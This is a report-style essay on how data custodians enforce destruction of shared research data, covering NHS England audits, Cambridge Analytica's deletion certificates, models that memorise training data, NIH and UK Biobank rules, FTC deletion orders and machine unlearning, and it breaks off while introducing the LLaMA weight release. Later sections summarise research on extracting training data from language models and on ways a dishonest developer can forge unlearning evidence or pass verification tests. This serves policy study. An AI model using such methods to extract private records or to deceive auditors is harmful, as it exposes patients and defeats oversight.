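The auditors also give an overall risk rating of low, medium, high or critical. NHS England publishes the report, and if there are findings to fix, the recipient agrees an action plan that the auditors review later. This can take months. NHS England audited Our Future Health, a large volunteer health study, in December 2024, and one observation was still open when the follow-up review ended in August 2025. The auditors passed it to another team to monitor.

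NHS England's *Data sharing audits 2026* (2026) lists four audits and one follow-up review for July. It does not give the number of agreements in force, so readers cannot work out what share of recipients NHS England audits, or how long a typical recipient might go before being audited. That share matters for deterrence, and NHS England could easily publish it.

### What the auditors found

In June 2025, NHS England audited the Home Office, which was using hospital statistics to evaluate drugs policy. The London School of Economics (LSE) had processed some of the data for the department and destroyed its data in June 2024. The Home Office had not sent NHS England the destruction certificate that the agreement required, so the auditors recorded an agreement nonconformity. The LSE then supplied the certificate, and the auditors closed the finding and rated the overall risk as low.

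The audit improved on attestation by producing a document that NHS England should already have had. But NHS England had apparently let a year pass without chasing it, and a routine reminder could have had the same result. The report does not describe any examination of the LSE's computers. The auditors conducted interviews by video and accepted the Home Office's confirmation of where it and its partners kept the data and backups. They acknowledge that they looked at only a sample of the department's activities and could not witness some controls they would normally assess on site.

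In July 2026, NHS England reported that an audit of Oxford's Nuffield Department of Population Health had found five agreement nonconformities. In one, the agreement allowed data to be processed only in the UK, but some had been processed elsewhere and nobody had told NHS England. The department showed during the audit that it had fixed the problem. An annual declaration might never have revealed the processing abroad, because the person filling in the form may not have known about it.

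Another finding at Oxford was that a research unit was supposed to audit the organisations that had received data under sub-licences and publish the results, but had not done so. NHS England had in effect delegated its checks on those copies to the unit.

Neither audit found a surviving copy of data that someone had certified as destroyed. The closest finding was Oxford's offshore processing, which put data where NHS England did not expect them, but the department was still entitled to use the data. A missing certificate shows only that the recipient's administration is poor. Poor administration makes a stray copy more likely, since a group that loses certificates may also lose disks, but the LSE could well have wiped everything on the day it said it did.

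An auditor who wanted to find undeclared copies could pick a project that closed two years ago, take a few of its patient ID numbers, and watch the IT department search shared drives, mailboxes and backups for them. This would take longer than reading policies over a video call and would still miss copies on a private laptop, but unlike a policy review, it would test whether the certificate was true.

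NHS England can suspend access, require destruction after a significant breach, or report a recipient to the Information Commissioner's Office. It balances any penalty against the possible harm to patient care, which is reasonable when the recipient is a hospital. Penalties seem to have been rare. Medical Xpress (2022), summarising a BMJ investigation, reported that the Commissioner's office could not say whether NHS Digital had ever reported an organisation for breaching an agreement, and that there were no examples of enforcement action. Natalie Banner, who formerly led a project on public understanding of patient data, told the BMJ that the system was failing to protect data adequately. For a missing certificate, a short freeze on new requests, as at CMS, would be more suitable than powers that NHS England is reluctant to use.

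### Deleting data that others may need to check

Destroying data can also conflict with good science. If another researcher doubts a paper five years after publication, someone needs the data to settle the question. In guidance on licences for mining published text and data, UC Berkeley argues that compulsory destruction is unworkable for academics because one analysis leads to the next, leaving projects with no clear end, and because researchers need to keep their datasets so that others can replicate and validate results.

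The lack of a clear end justifies flexible renewals more than it justifies keeping data indefinitely. CMS deals with it by letting a university move a file from one approved agreement to another. Replication is a more serious objection to destroying the data, because a Medicare researcher who has closed an agreement may keep only de-identified results. Anyone who wanted to rerun the analysis would have to apply and pay for the files again.

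The simplest compromise custodians have tried is to let the recipient keep some data. A Salisbury University data transfer agreement allows one copy where records-retention rules require it, much as dbGaP allows an encrypted minimum. *Data Security Attachments SAP*, a set of terms for US justice statistics, includes the option of destroying identifiable material after a three-year retention period. A time limit is better than an open-ended exception because it gives the custodian a date to follow up, but three years may be too short for a dispute over an influential paper.

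Add Health and ICPSR exempt the investigator's "scholarly work" from destruction. This protects articles and probably most of the tables in them. But both agreements extend the exemption to work that "incorporates" the restricted data, so a researcher could argue that a merged dataset is scholarly work. ICPSR's definition of a derivative counts against that reading because it covers any file or statistic that could expose a participant. Still, the agreements would be safer if they stated that the exemption does not cover records of individuals.

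Another compromise is to delete the data but keep the code for reproducing the results. UK LLC, which runs a British analysis platform for long-term population studies, locks researchers out when a project expires and deletes the project's data files, including intermediate files, six months later. It archives the code and documentation, according to *Finishing your project* (UK LLC, 2026). If someone later questions a finding, an approved researcher could in principle run the archived code on the custodian's data. The six-month delay also allows some time to restore access if a journal's reviewers ask for another analysis.

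Journals can check results before researchers delete the data. The AEA Data Editor's *Using Restricted-Access Data* describes how staff at the American Economic Association handle restricted data when they rerun the code behind an article. They obtain the data, signing an agreement where necessary, and keep them in a designated folder. After the check, they delete the data from the drive and confirm that none remain on their computing cluster or cloud storage. This process temporarily creates another copy, but the staff know from the start everywhere it might be, while many research groups don't know this about their own copies. The check won't help a critic who raises a new objection years later.

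That critic needs the custodian to have kept the exact version of the data that the authors used. If it has, the recipient has much less reason to keep a copy. But custodians correct errors and remove participants who withdraw, and ICPSR does not guarantee that it can supply identical files even to a researcher who paid it to store them. A custodian that requires destruction should therefore keep a dated version of each release, or at least a record of every later change. It could then remove withdrawn participants and measure how much that changes the result. Berkeley's objection is harder to answer for commercial text collections, because the publisher may have no interest in keeping an old version so that someone else can replicate a study.

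## Facebook and Cambridge Analytica: reliance on signed certificates

In April 2017 Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, certified to Facebook that it had destroyed data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Less than a year later, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, searched the company's premises under a warrant and took away its computers. Signed certificates are rarely checked against the signatory's own disks, so the case is informative even though Cambridge Analytica was very different from a university research group.

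Facebook had never approved Cambridge Analytica to hold the data. It let outside developers collect users' data through apps, but its policy barred them from selling the data or passing it to anyone who meant to profit from it. Facebook later concluded that one developer, an academic, had broken that policy.

### From a personality quiz to a voter database

Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, created a Facebook app for research in November 2013. At the time, an app could also collect data about its users' friends. Facebook announced in April 2014 that it would end this, but gave existing apps another year. Cambridge Analytica wanted to target political advertising by personality and had no app of its own, so it needed a partner with one. Witnesses told the ICO that the company first approached another Cambridge academic, David Stillwell, who refused because of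 data protection concerns (*Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns*, 2018). Kogan agreed to work with the company.

Kogan set up a company, Global Science Research (GSR), which signed a contract in June 2014 with SCL Elections, the British company behind Cambridge Analytica. The two shared staff and a chief executive, Alexander Nix. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019), a case brought by the US Federal Trade Commission, the project had four steps:

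1. A survey firm paid at least 250,000 Americans a few dollars each to take a personality test and let the app collect their Facebook data. The app promised not to download anything identifiable, but it collected each person's Facebook ID.
2. The app also collected the names, birthdates, locations and "likes" of 50 to 65 million of their friends.
3. Kogan used the test results to train an algorithm that predicted personality from likes alone, then used it to score the friends.
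4. GSR matched the scores to voter records that SCL had supplied, and sent the matched records back.

At first GSR kept the raw Facebook data and SCL received only the matched records and scores. In January 2015 SCL agreed to buy more data. The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged in a complaint against Facebook (SEC 2019) that Cambridge Analytica paid £200,000 for names, birthdays, locations, scores and selected likes covering about 30 million Americans. In April GSR agreed to add the data it had used to train the algorithm. The transfers ended in May 2015.

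SCL merged all this into a larger database of voter files and consumer records. In its final letter to Parliament, ICO (2020) described how the company then built further models from the Facebook data to predict partisanship, among other things, and used them to score everyone in the database. A voter whose Facebook data Kogan never collected could therefore have had a score based partly on other people's likes.

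### Four assurances

The Guardian reported on the arrangement on 11 December 2015. Facebook contacted Kogan and Cambridge Analytica that day. Soon afterwards, it told both to delete the personality scores and told Kogan to also delete everything the app had collected. Over the next sixteen months, Facebook received the assurances below.

| Date | What Facebook was told | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|
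| December 2015 | Kogan and Cambridge Analytica: Kogan had handed over personality scores | Both later certified that he had also handed over raw Facebook data |
| By January 2016 | Cambridge Analytica: it had deleted what it received | Its staff deleted more of the data in April 2017 |
| June 2016 | Kogan: he had deleted all the data from the app | The FTC alleged that unnamed people or organisations still held the data or models based on them |
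| About 3 April 2017 | Nix, for SCL: it had destroyed all the data | The FTC made the same allegation, and staff told the ICO that some models might have survived |

Sources describe the second assurance differently. Facebook later told British MPs it was a "legal certification from January 2016", according to Bailiwick Express. The SEC complaint states only that Cambridge Analytica told Facebook it had deleted the data, and dates the company's certification to April 2017.

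Asking for certificates produced some new information. Kogan's certificate was part of a settlement agreement with Facebook, and in it he disclosed the transfer of raw data that he and Cambridge Analytica had not mentioned six months earlier. Facebook therefore knew by June 2016 that Cambridge Analytica's first account was incomplete, but it did not have a matching certificate from the company for another ten months.

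### What Facebook did to check

Facebook told the MPs that following up later media reports about Cambridge Analytica "led us back" to the certification. That was circular, because the certification was what needed checking.

Cambridge Analytica was also one of Facebook's advertising clients, and the SEC alleged that some of Facebook's advertising staff knew between August and November 2016 that the firm was naming its target audiences after personality traits. This was a good reason to ask to see the firm's systems, though it didn't prove that the firm still had Kogan's data, because it could have built the audiences from other survey data it held. Facebook settled the SEC's case for $100 million without admitting or denying the allegations, according to Hunton's *Facebook to Settle with SEC for $100 Million*.

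A simpler check would have been to ask GSR's co-founder, Joseph Chancellor, where the data had gone. He had started work at Facebook on 9 November 2015, a month before the Guardian's report. In *Questions for the Record* (2018), its answers to a Senate committee, Facebook said it had found no connection between his job there and his work with Kogan. It did not mention asking him about the copies.

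Facebook suspended Cambridge Analytica in March 2018, as the press prepared new reports. By October, Facebook wanted a forensic audit to test the certificates, but the ICO had the only known copy of the firm's systems. That month the ICO fined Facebook £500,000. The South China Morning Post quoted the ICO's conclusion that Facebook "did not do enough" after December 2015 to ensure that those holding the data had deleted them.

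Facebook appealed, arguing that there was no evidence that Kogan had shared British users' data with Cambridge Analytica, according to Research Live's *Facebook to appeal against £500,000 ICO fine*. The ICO supported this argument in a 2020 letter, which concluded that Cambridge Analytica could not have used Kogan's data in the Brexit referendum because the data concerned American voters. But the argument is irrelevant to whether Facebook had checked the deletion. Facebook withdrew its appeal and paid the fine without admitting liability, as The Canary reported, so no tribunal ruled on the criticism. In its statement on the agreement, ICO (2019) referred to "suspected failings".

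### What the search found

The ICO's first search began at 8 p.m. on 23 March 2018 and lasted seven hours. Over the whole investigation, its staff reviewed 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents. Some of the devices were encrypted, and some servers were disconnected and physically damaged. The work took two and a half years, and even then the ICO could not always determine whether a file came from Kogan. The ICO had legal search powers that no custodian has, so a private audit would probably have left at least as many questions open.

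Internal emails and interviews with former staff provided the best evidence about the deletion. In early 2016, employees searched the servers by keyword to find and delete the data GSR had sent. In April 2017, around the time Nix signed the certificate, they ran scripts that removed more data from linked databases and backups, including the "kogan_import" database and data stored with Amazon's cloud service. The assurance of January 2016 was therefore wrong, and Cambridge Analytica had kept some of the data for another fifteen months.

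A keyword search is a weak way to find data that should have been deleted. It will find a file with Kogan's name on it, but it can easily miss a column of personality scores that someone has renamed and merged into a table of Ohio voters.

It is harder to judge the certificate of April 2017. Nix certified that SCL had accounted for the data and that they were "permanently deleted and destroyed from both active and redundant storage". The evidence against this comes from several places:

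- Employees told the ICO that, despite some efforts at deletion, some of the company's "proprietary data models" built on the Facebook data might have survived.
- The ICO found excerpts of what appeared to be Kogan's data at various stages of processing, but its letter does not give their dates or locations.
- It also found signs that staff were confused about whether the deletion had worked.
- The FTC alleged in July 2019 that "individuals or other entities" still had the data or models based on them, without naming anyone.

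The FTC later made its allegation a formal finding against Cambridge Analytica, but only because the company never answered the complaint. FTC rules then allowed the agency to treat the alleged facts as established, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Opinion Holds False Express Privacy Claims are Material*.

It is also unclear whether the certificate covered models. The part that the ICO quotes covers Facebook data gathered by the app and received from GSR or Kogan. A lawyer could argue that this excludes a model SCL had trained itself. But Facebook told the Senate committee that the certificates it obtained covered "any derivatives". If so, a surviving model would make the certificate false even if SCL had erased every raw record.

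The certificate was very probably incomplete, and the evidence of this is stronger for models than for raw data. It is much less clear whether Nix knew. In the emails, staff were trying to work out whether they had deleted everything, which looks more like disorder than a plan. Investigators also found passwords on Post-it notes on the office walls. But the December 2015 account is hard to attribute to forgetfulness, because the company had bought the raw data that same year. The ICO also found that Cambridge Analytica had later planned to move its data offshore to avoid regulatory scrutiny, but it stopped trading before it could.

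The ICO's investigation also relied partly on certificates. For copies that were not on the machines it had seized, the ICO required the people and organisations it contacted to certify that they had deleted what they held. Kogan had shared data with the University of Toronto, colleagues at Cambridge and a company called Eunoia Technologies, and the ICO had found some in individuals' Gmail accounts.

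### The FTC's order to a company that had closed

The FTC issued its final order in the FTC's *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* on 25 November 2019, to take effect 60 days after service. It gave Cambridge Analytica three tasks:

- Within 10 days of the order taking effect, give the FTC a sworn list of everyone with whom it had shared the data or anything derived from them, with addresses and phone numbers.
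- Within the same 10 days, destroy the data and "any information or work product, including any algorithms or equations" that originated from them "in whole or in part".
- Within 30 days, confirm under penalty of perjury that it had done so.

The company could keep material as long as a government agency or a legal obligation required, but could not use, sell or benefit from it in the meantime.

The second task covers what the certificate's wording left out. If SCL trained a partisanship model mostly on voter files and partly on Facebook likes, it had to delete both the model and its scores. The FTC has since ordered other companies to delete trained models. The list of recipients may be even more useful, because a regulator could then check them too. A custodian could easily ask for such a list at close-out.

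But the order relied on the company to comply and to swear that it had. Cambridge Analytica had been bankrupt since May 2018, Nix had left, and SCL was in liquidation. If an insolvency official had to swear the statement instead, the threat of perjury would make them careful about signing, but they would have little idea which backups the scripts had reached in 2017.

The FTC gave itself some means of checking. Cambridge Analytica had to let it inspect and copy relevant records and computer equipment, provide the passwords, and warn it before abandoning any records. These powers covered only what the company possessed or controlled, and the UK Information Commissioner's Office held the seized machines. The 10-day and 30-day deadlines for data held by a regulator would start only when the company got the data back.

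When the ICO began returning equipment to SCL's administrators in 2020, it made sure, where necessary, that any data, models and derivatives were destroyed. The people several items came from had disowned them, so the ICO arranged for its forensic contractor to destroy them. This is the best evidence of destruction in the case because it comes from a regulator that held the devices, but it covers only those devices. The FTC's public case page, *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica LLC*, lists the matter as closed. The FTC does not appear to have published a sworn statement from the company.

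### Who was held responsible

A signed certificate records who gave an assurance, what it said and when. Facebook could hold Kogan to the certificate he signed, and SCL to the one Nix signed, much more easily than it could prove what someone had promised on the phone.

Nobody seems to have been punished for a false certificate. The FTC brought three charges against Cambridge Analytica, one over the app's promise to users and two over the company's claims about a scheme for transferring data from Europe. The complaint mentions the deletion certificates only as background. The ICO prosecuted SCL, which was fined £18,000, in a case about an American professor's request to see his own data. Nix was disqualified from serving as a company director for seven years after the ICO referred "various conduct issues" to the Insolvency Service, but the ICO's letter does not link the ban to the certificate.

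The ICO had intended to fine SCL heavily for misusing the data, but decided against it once the company was insolvent, because the money would have come from its creditors. GSR had already dissolved in October 2017, sixteen months after Kogan signed. A custodian that wants to hold a company to its certificate should therefore check the certificate within weeks, while the company still has money, staff and computers.

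The FTC also reached settlements with Kogan and Nix personally (FTC, 2019). This was sensible because dissolving a company would not end their obligations.

### A company's incentives and a university's

Cambridge Analytica had strong reasons to keep what it had bought. Besides the £200,000, it and SCL had spent more than $500,000 on running the app and analysing the results, and they told Kogan that clients had responded very well. The ICO and some of the company's own staff doubted that the models worked well on new people, but the company was still selling the service.

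Facebook also had no further data to withhold. By May 2015, Cambridge Analytica had received all the data it had contracted for, just as Facebook was ending apps' access to friends' data. But Facebook could have withheld advertising by suspending the firm's account in December 2015 until someone had inspected the firm's systems. Cambridge Analytica placed political advertising on Facebook, so it would have had a strong reason to agree.

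A university, by contrast, will usually want more data from the same custodian, which is why UK Biobank can use access to its platform as leverage. It will also still exist in ten years, and it rarely has a product that depends on keeping one dataset. An individual researcher may still be tempted to keep the data, for example to finish a paper. Kogan was a university employee, but he did this work through his own company, so the university had not signed the contract and did not risk losing future access. Custodians should check that the institution they are relying on has signed.

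The Cambridge Analytica case provides almost no evidence about how often research recipients falsely certify that they have deleted data. People know about it because it became a scandal, and a single known failure could occur whether the rate of false certification is one in twenty or one in two thousand.

Some of the causes would also apply to an honest university. A keyword search of the geneticist's server could miss her merged tables, and any model she had trained on them, as easily as SCL's could in 2016. A register of copies like the one UK Biobank requires would be more useful if it also listed merged tables and trained models.

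## Models trained on data that must be destroyed

Suppose the geneticist uses her 5,000 kidney genomes to train a model that fills in unmeasured variants. When her approval ends, she wipes the server, the snapshots and the student's laptop, but keeps the model, a single file of weights with no table of patients. Whether she has destroyed the data depends on what information about the genomes remains in the weights, and custodians disagree about how to treat such a file.

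### How a model can retain a record

Training gradually adjusts a model's weights so that its predictions better fit the training records. The weights mostly capture patterns common to many records, such as which genetic variants people tend to inherit together. But training can also improve the fit by capturing details specific to one record, especially if that record is unusual or appears several times.

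*Memorisation* means that the weights have stored a particular record, or a recognisable part of it, and not just the general pattern. *Extraction* means using the model to recover that record, for example by supplying the first part of a patient's genotypes and letting the model complete the rest. *Membership inference* means working out whether a given record was in the training data, without recovering any data. The usual method works because models make smaller errors on records they were trained on. If the geneticist's model is far more accurate on one man's genome than similar models trained without it, he was probably in her dataset.

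Membership inference can reveal something new about a person, even though whoever attempts it must already have much of that person's record. If everyone in the dataset has kidney disease, for example, membership reveals a diagnosis. Geneticists have known about this problem since 2008, when Homer and colleagues showed that published summary statistics could reveal whether a person's DNA was in a study. NIH took such statistics off the open web that year and reopened access to most of them a decade later.

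Extracting training data from large language models is cheap. In *Scalable extraction of training data from (production) language models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of its training data word for word.

In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), Li and colleagues tested language models that had been further trained on medical texts, standard medical benchmarks or more than 13,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven health system. They found memorisation in all three settings, at higher rates than earlier researchers had reported for general-purpose models. Some of it was useful, such as recall of clinical guidelines, but the models also reproduced sensitive clinical content.

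Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested a model trained on coded hospital records. They gave it varying amounts of a patient's history and checked whether it revealed more about that patient than it could have inferred from similar patients. The model leaked more when they gave it more of the history. This limits the practical danger, because someone who needs a dozen dated lab results to extract one more gains little. The danger is less limited for patients with rare conditions and for single facts that do serious harm if revealed, such as an HIV diagnosis.

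Results from models trained on text and hospital codes may not carry over to genomes, which are much longer and mostly shared between people. *Regulating genome language models* (2025) points out that the genetic information in a genome model's weights is hard to audit, and that anyone who obtained released weights could probe them to identify participants. A custodian therefore has to set a rule before it can measure the risk of a particular model.

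### NIH's pause on keeping and sharing models

On 28 March 2025 NIH decided to treat generative models as data. In NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), a notice numbered NOT-OD-25-081, the agency classed generative AI models that approved users develop from controlled-access data as data derivatives, "including model parameters". This brought them under the destruction clause in dbGaP's agreement. Until NIH issues further guidance, these terms apply:

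- Researchers may continue to develop generative models with the data if NIH has approved that use.
- They may share a model or its parameters only with collaborators who are also approved users.
- They may not keep the model or its parameters after close-out.
- They may ask to renew an expiring project so that they can go on using the model.

NIH also reminded researchers that pasting controlled-access data into a public AI tool breaches the agreement.

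In one sentence, NIH describes "sharing, retaining, or training" generative models on the data as a disclosure risk that "violates" the agreement, but it then permits training. The specific terms permitting training presumably prevail. NIH also does not define generative AI. A model that generates plausible genotypes is clearly covered, but one that only estimates a patient's risk of kidney failure probably is not, even though membership inference can work on both.

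It is also unclear whether a university could keep a model under the exception for retained data. NIH's agreement allows encrypted copies of the minimum data needed to satisfy a journal or a retention policy, and a model behind a published paper might seem to qualify. The notice bans keeping models and mentions no exception, but the ban applies "as instructed in" the clause that contains the exception.

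If the geneticist needs only her model, she must still renew the whole project, which also entitles her to keep the 5,000 genomes. A rule meant to limit leaks from models may therefore lead researchers to keep the raw data longer, and those data are far more revealing than the models.

Two months later, NIH described the restrictions as a temporary pause. Its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) attributed them to the risk that models memorise and leak their training data. NIH asked for evidence by 16 July 2025 on the size of that risk and on techniques that reduce it, and promised guidance on how researchers could keep and share models.

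NIH does not appear to have issued that guidance by early December 2026, more than 20 months after the pause began. The requirements in NIH's December 2025 draft policy on controlled-access data do not mention generative models. In its comments on that draft, the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) urged NIH to explicitly support reproducible AI development within controlled-access environments.

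A pause is justified because NIH can lift it at any time but cannot recall a model once researchers have posted it publicly. That does not justify an indefinite pause. Researchers reasonably complain that nobody outside the project can rerun a published model that its developers had to delete, and that the pause treats a model with no measurable leakage the same as one that reproduces genomes.

Enforcement is harder for models than for data. *Biomedical data repositories require governance for artificial intelligence/machine learning applications* (2025) argues that repositories often lack the staff and legal tools to monitor whether users comply, and that temporarily cutting off access is unlikely to deter misuse. A file of weights contains none of the ID numbers that UK Biobank uses to find and trace its data, so a scanner would have to rely on the model's name or description. An investigator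 who doesn't think of a model as data could also keep one and still tick dbGaP's close-out box in good faith.

### UK Biobank and UK LLC

UK Biobank lets researchers keep their trained models. Under its undated guide, *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*, researchers own both the architecture and the parameters of a model, but must return the parameters so that UK Biobank can offer them to other researchers. The guide classes returned parameters as part of the "Results Data", which UK Biobank's 2022 agreement exempts from destruction. The geneticist could therefore apparently keep a model trained on UK Biobank data after her project ended, whereas NIH would have made her delete it.

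She could also give the model to others, unless it could do any of the following:

- retrieve actual participants' records, in whole or in part
- generate equivalent records, real or synthetic
- otherwise provide a research environment comparable to having the data

UK Biobank treats sharing a model of that kind as sharing the data themselves. The test is sensible because it depends on what a model can reveal, not on whether someone calls it generative. However, it is weak because the researcher applies it herself. She wants to publish and may never have attempted an extraction attack, and the guide does not specify a method or a pass mark.

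UK Biobank's Oversight Committee was more concerned in June 2026. It saw "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them, and called for an expedited review as part of its wider study of re-identification. UK Biobank does not appear to have published a new rule on trained models since then. For now, its platform plans have much the same effect as a ban on exports, because Collins told researchers they would not be able to download any results when the platform first reopened. Once downloads resume, the people or software checking outgoing files will have to decide how to handle weights. Unlike a table of patients, which a checker can recognise by looking at it, a file of weights looks much the same whether or not the model has memorised anyone's records.

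UK LLC, the British platform for long-term population studies, avoids that judgement by not letting researchers take any models out. Its December 2025 policy set this rule but let researchers ask to bring existing models in. In May 2026 UK LLC banned bringing in pre-trained models and weights too, though it expects to relax that ban as the risks become clearer.

| | NIH | UK Biobank | UK LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
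| Models covered | Generative | Any AI model trained on participants' records | Any AI model |
| Sharing outside the project | Only with approved users | Allowed if the model cannot reproduce or replace the data | Not allowed |
| Keeping the model afterwards | Not allowed, but projects can renew | Apparently allowed | Cannot leave the platform |
| Who judges the risk | NIH, with one rule for all | The researcher | UK LLC, with one rule for all |

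Only UK LLC's rule can work without the recipient's cooperation when approval ends, because the model stays on a system run for the custodian. But the rule also prevents hospitals from using a model built there, however safe the model is.

### Orders to delete commercial models

The FTC has gone further than any research custodian in ordering companies to delete models. Cambridge Analytica had already collapsed when it received such an order, but the next orders applied to companies that were still operating.

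Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had used millions of face images from users' photos to develop facial recognition technology, which it sold to other businesses. The FTC also alleged that Everalbum had kept photos it had promised to delete when users closed their accounts. The final order of May 2021 gave Everalbum 90 days to delete any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users.

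WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, offered a weight-loss app called Kurbo to children as young as eight. In 2022 the government alleged that the company had collected the children's data without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. The company agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data it had collected illegally and destroy any algorithms derived from that data.

The phrase "in whole or in part" means the FTC does not have to show that a model memorised anyone. If a company used the data to train a model, the company must destroy the model. The FTC's purpose also differs from NIH's. The FTC wanted to stop companies from profiting from data they should never have had, and a model can be profitable even if it cannot reproduce anyone's face. A research custodian has less reason to be so strict, because its recipients had permission when they trained their models.

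Everalbum had to swear to the FTC in writing, under penalty of perjury, that it had deleted the models. The FTC's orders also usually require a later compliance report and let the agency demand further reports and records. These requirements are stronger than a ticked box, because a company that lies risks prosecution and its staff may reveal the lie. But they are still attestations, and even an honest company can overlook an experimental version of a model.

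The FTC's 2023 settlement with Rite Aid over facial recognition in shops also required the pharmacy chain to tell third parties to delete images and the algorithms they had built from them.

### Removing data from a model

Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular records from a model while keeping the rest of what it learned. The surest method is to delete those records and train again from scratch with new random starting weights, because the new model can't have memorised records it was never trained on. But training a large model can cost millions of dollars, and a custodian might ask for removals every month.

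Bourtoule and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, reduced the retraining needed to remove a record by splitting the training data into separate shards, training a model on each and combining the models' predictions. The developer then retrains only the model that used the record. On two smaller datasets, this was 4.63 and 2.45 times as fast as retraining everything.

Sharding avoids much retraining only when few records are removed. If the geneticist splits her 5,000 patients into ten shards and one patient withdraws, she retrains one model out of ten. But if NIH recalls 77 participants, as it once did after a faulty upload to dbGaP, she would almost certainly have to retrain all ten, because the chance that a given shard contains none of the 77 is about 0.9 to the power of 77, or 0.03%.

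Approximate unlearning takes less computation. The developer starts from the existing weights and adjusts them, for example by training the model to do worse on the records it should forget while keeping its performance on the others. The resulting model may behave as if the records were gone while its weights still contain much of the information. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) tested several approximate methods that also tried to preserve the model's usefulness. The models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. That figure rose to 83% after the researchers compressed the weights to four bits each, a routine step for running a model on cheaper hardware. The adjustments were so small that rounding the weights undid many of them.

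Deeb and Roger (2024) used a different attack in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They retrained unlearned models on some of the facts the models were meant to forget, then tested them on other, unrelated facts from the same set. This recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning, so most of the information must still have been in the weights. Approximate unlearning may be adequate for a chatbot that a company controls, but a recipient who keeps the weights can compress or retrain them to try to recover the information.

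Unlearning is also poorly suited to most close-outs. It is useful when the records to be removed are a small part of the training data, but at close-out the recipient has to remove the custodian's whole dataset. If the geneticist trained only on those 5,000 genomes, removing them would leave nothing to train on, so she might as well delete the model. If she started from a public model and trained it further on the genomes, she could go back to the public version, which removes their influence exactly, takes no retraining and is easy to explain to a custodian. Unlearning is more promising when participants withdraw during a project, or when a model combines several sources and only one approval has expired.

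### Why the final weights cannot prove removal

A custodian may not be able to confirm that records are gone by inspecting the finished model. Suppose a model has one weight, the average kidney function of the patients in its training data, and three patients score 40, 60 and 80. The weight is 60. If the patient who scored 60 withdraws and the researcher retrains the model on the other two, the weight is still 60, so the custodian cannot tell from it whether the researcher removed that patient's record.

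Thudi and colleagues (2022) extended this argument to neural networks in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. A network usually learns from small batches of records. At each step, the training program calculates how changing each weight would affect the error on each record, averages the results over the batch and adjusts the weights accordingly. Two different batches with the same average produce the same new weights. The paper's method replaces every batch that contains the unwanted record with another batch that has almost the same average. This gives the developer a plausible training history that omits the record but leads to nearly the same weights, so the developer could claim to have unlearned the record without changing the model. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the weights alone cannot prove unlearning, and that a developer can only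 offer auditors evidence about the procedure it followed.

In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), Baluta and colleagues gave conditions under which no other batch could have produced exactly the same weights at a given step, and every step they sampled met those conditions. They also found that small discrepancies grew during training into clearly different final models. An auditor who reran the whole training history and insisted on an exact match could therefore catch a forgery that only nearly reproduces the weights. In practice, the same training program can give slightly different results on different hardware, so auditors usually have to allow some tolerance, which a forger can exploit. Even an exact-match audit requires the full training history and the data, not just the final weights.

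### Whether the tests can be trusted

Membership inference is a less demanding check, which tests whether the records can still be identified as training data. If the attack fails, the model may no longer retain the records, or the attack may just be weak. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy* (Hayes and colleagues, 2024) showed that the usual tests, which apply one attack to every record, overestimate the protection. Attacks tailored to each record were much better at detecting which records had been used in training.

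A positive result can also mislead. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests have no sound estimate of their false positive rate. Estimating it requires comparable records that were definitely not used in training, and these are hard to find afterwards. The paper suggests adding randomly chosen marker records to the data before training, or extracting a record from the model.

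A custodian is unusually well placed to solve this problem because it decides what to release. Suppose it withholds the records of 1,000 randomly chosen participants, and later tests a recipient's model on those records and on the records of 1,000 participants that it did release. If the test flags 1% of records that were not in a model's training data and 5% of those that were, the custodian would expect about 10 flags in the withheld group and, if the recipient had trained the model on the release, about 50 in the other. A gap that large would hardly ever occur by chance.

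The same test gives very little information about one person. If the custodian starts with a 50% chance that a withdrawn participant's data is still in the model, a flag raises that chance to 83%, but the absence of a flag lowers it only to 49%. So the custodian could detect that someone had used its dataset but could not assure an individual volunteer that a model no longer retained their data.

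All this assumes that the recipient is not trying to cheat the test. In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed ways for a dishonest developer to pass two kinds of test while keeping information from the data it claimed to have removed. In one, the data's owner plants marked records and looks for a telltale response from the model. In the other, the developer supplies a record of its retraining for the owner to reproduce.

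A custodian can avoid much of this by running the training on its own platform. It would then know which records were used, and could require a method such as differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit how much any one person's record can affect the weights. With the strictest form and a privacy setting of 1, someone who examined the finished model could raise their estimate of the odds that a given person's record was used by a factor of at most about 2.7. The noise makes the model less accurate, particularly for small groups such as patients with a rare kidney disease. A recipient could use the same method on its own servers, but the custodian would again have to trust that the recipient had done so and had not also trained a second model without the noise.

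## Model weights given to approved researchers: the LLaMA release

Sometimes the owner lends out the model itself, as Meta did in February 2023 when it offered approved researchers copies of LLaMA, a family of language models. About a week later, anyone could download the models.

### From approved access to public download

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Few researchers could study large language models closely at the time, because training and running one took so much computing power. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) invited applications for access to the weights from academics, people in government and civil society, and industry laboratories. Meta would decide case by case and allow only noncommercial research.

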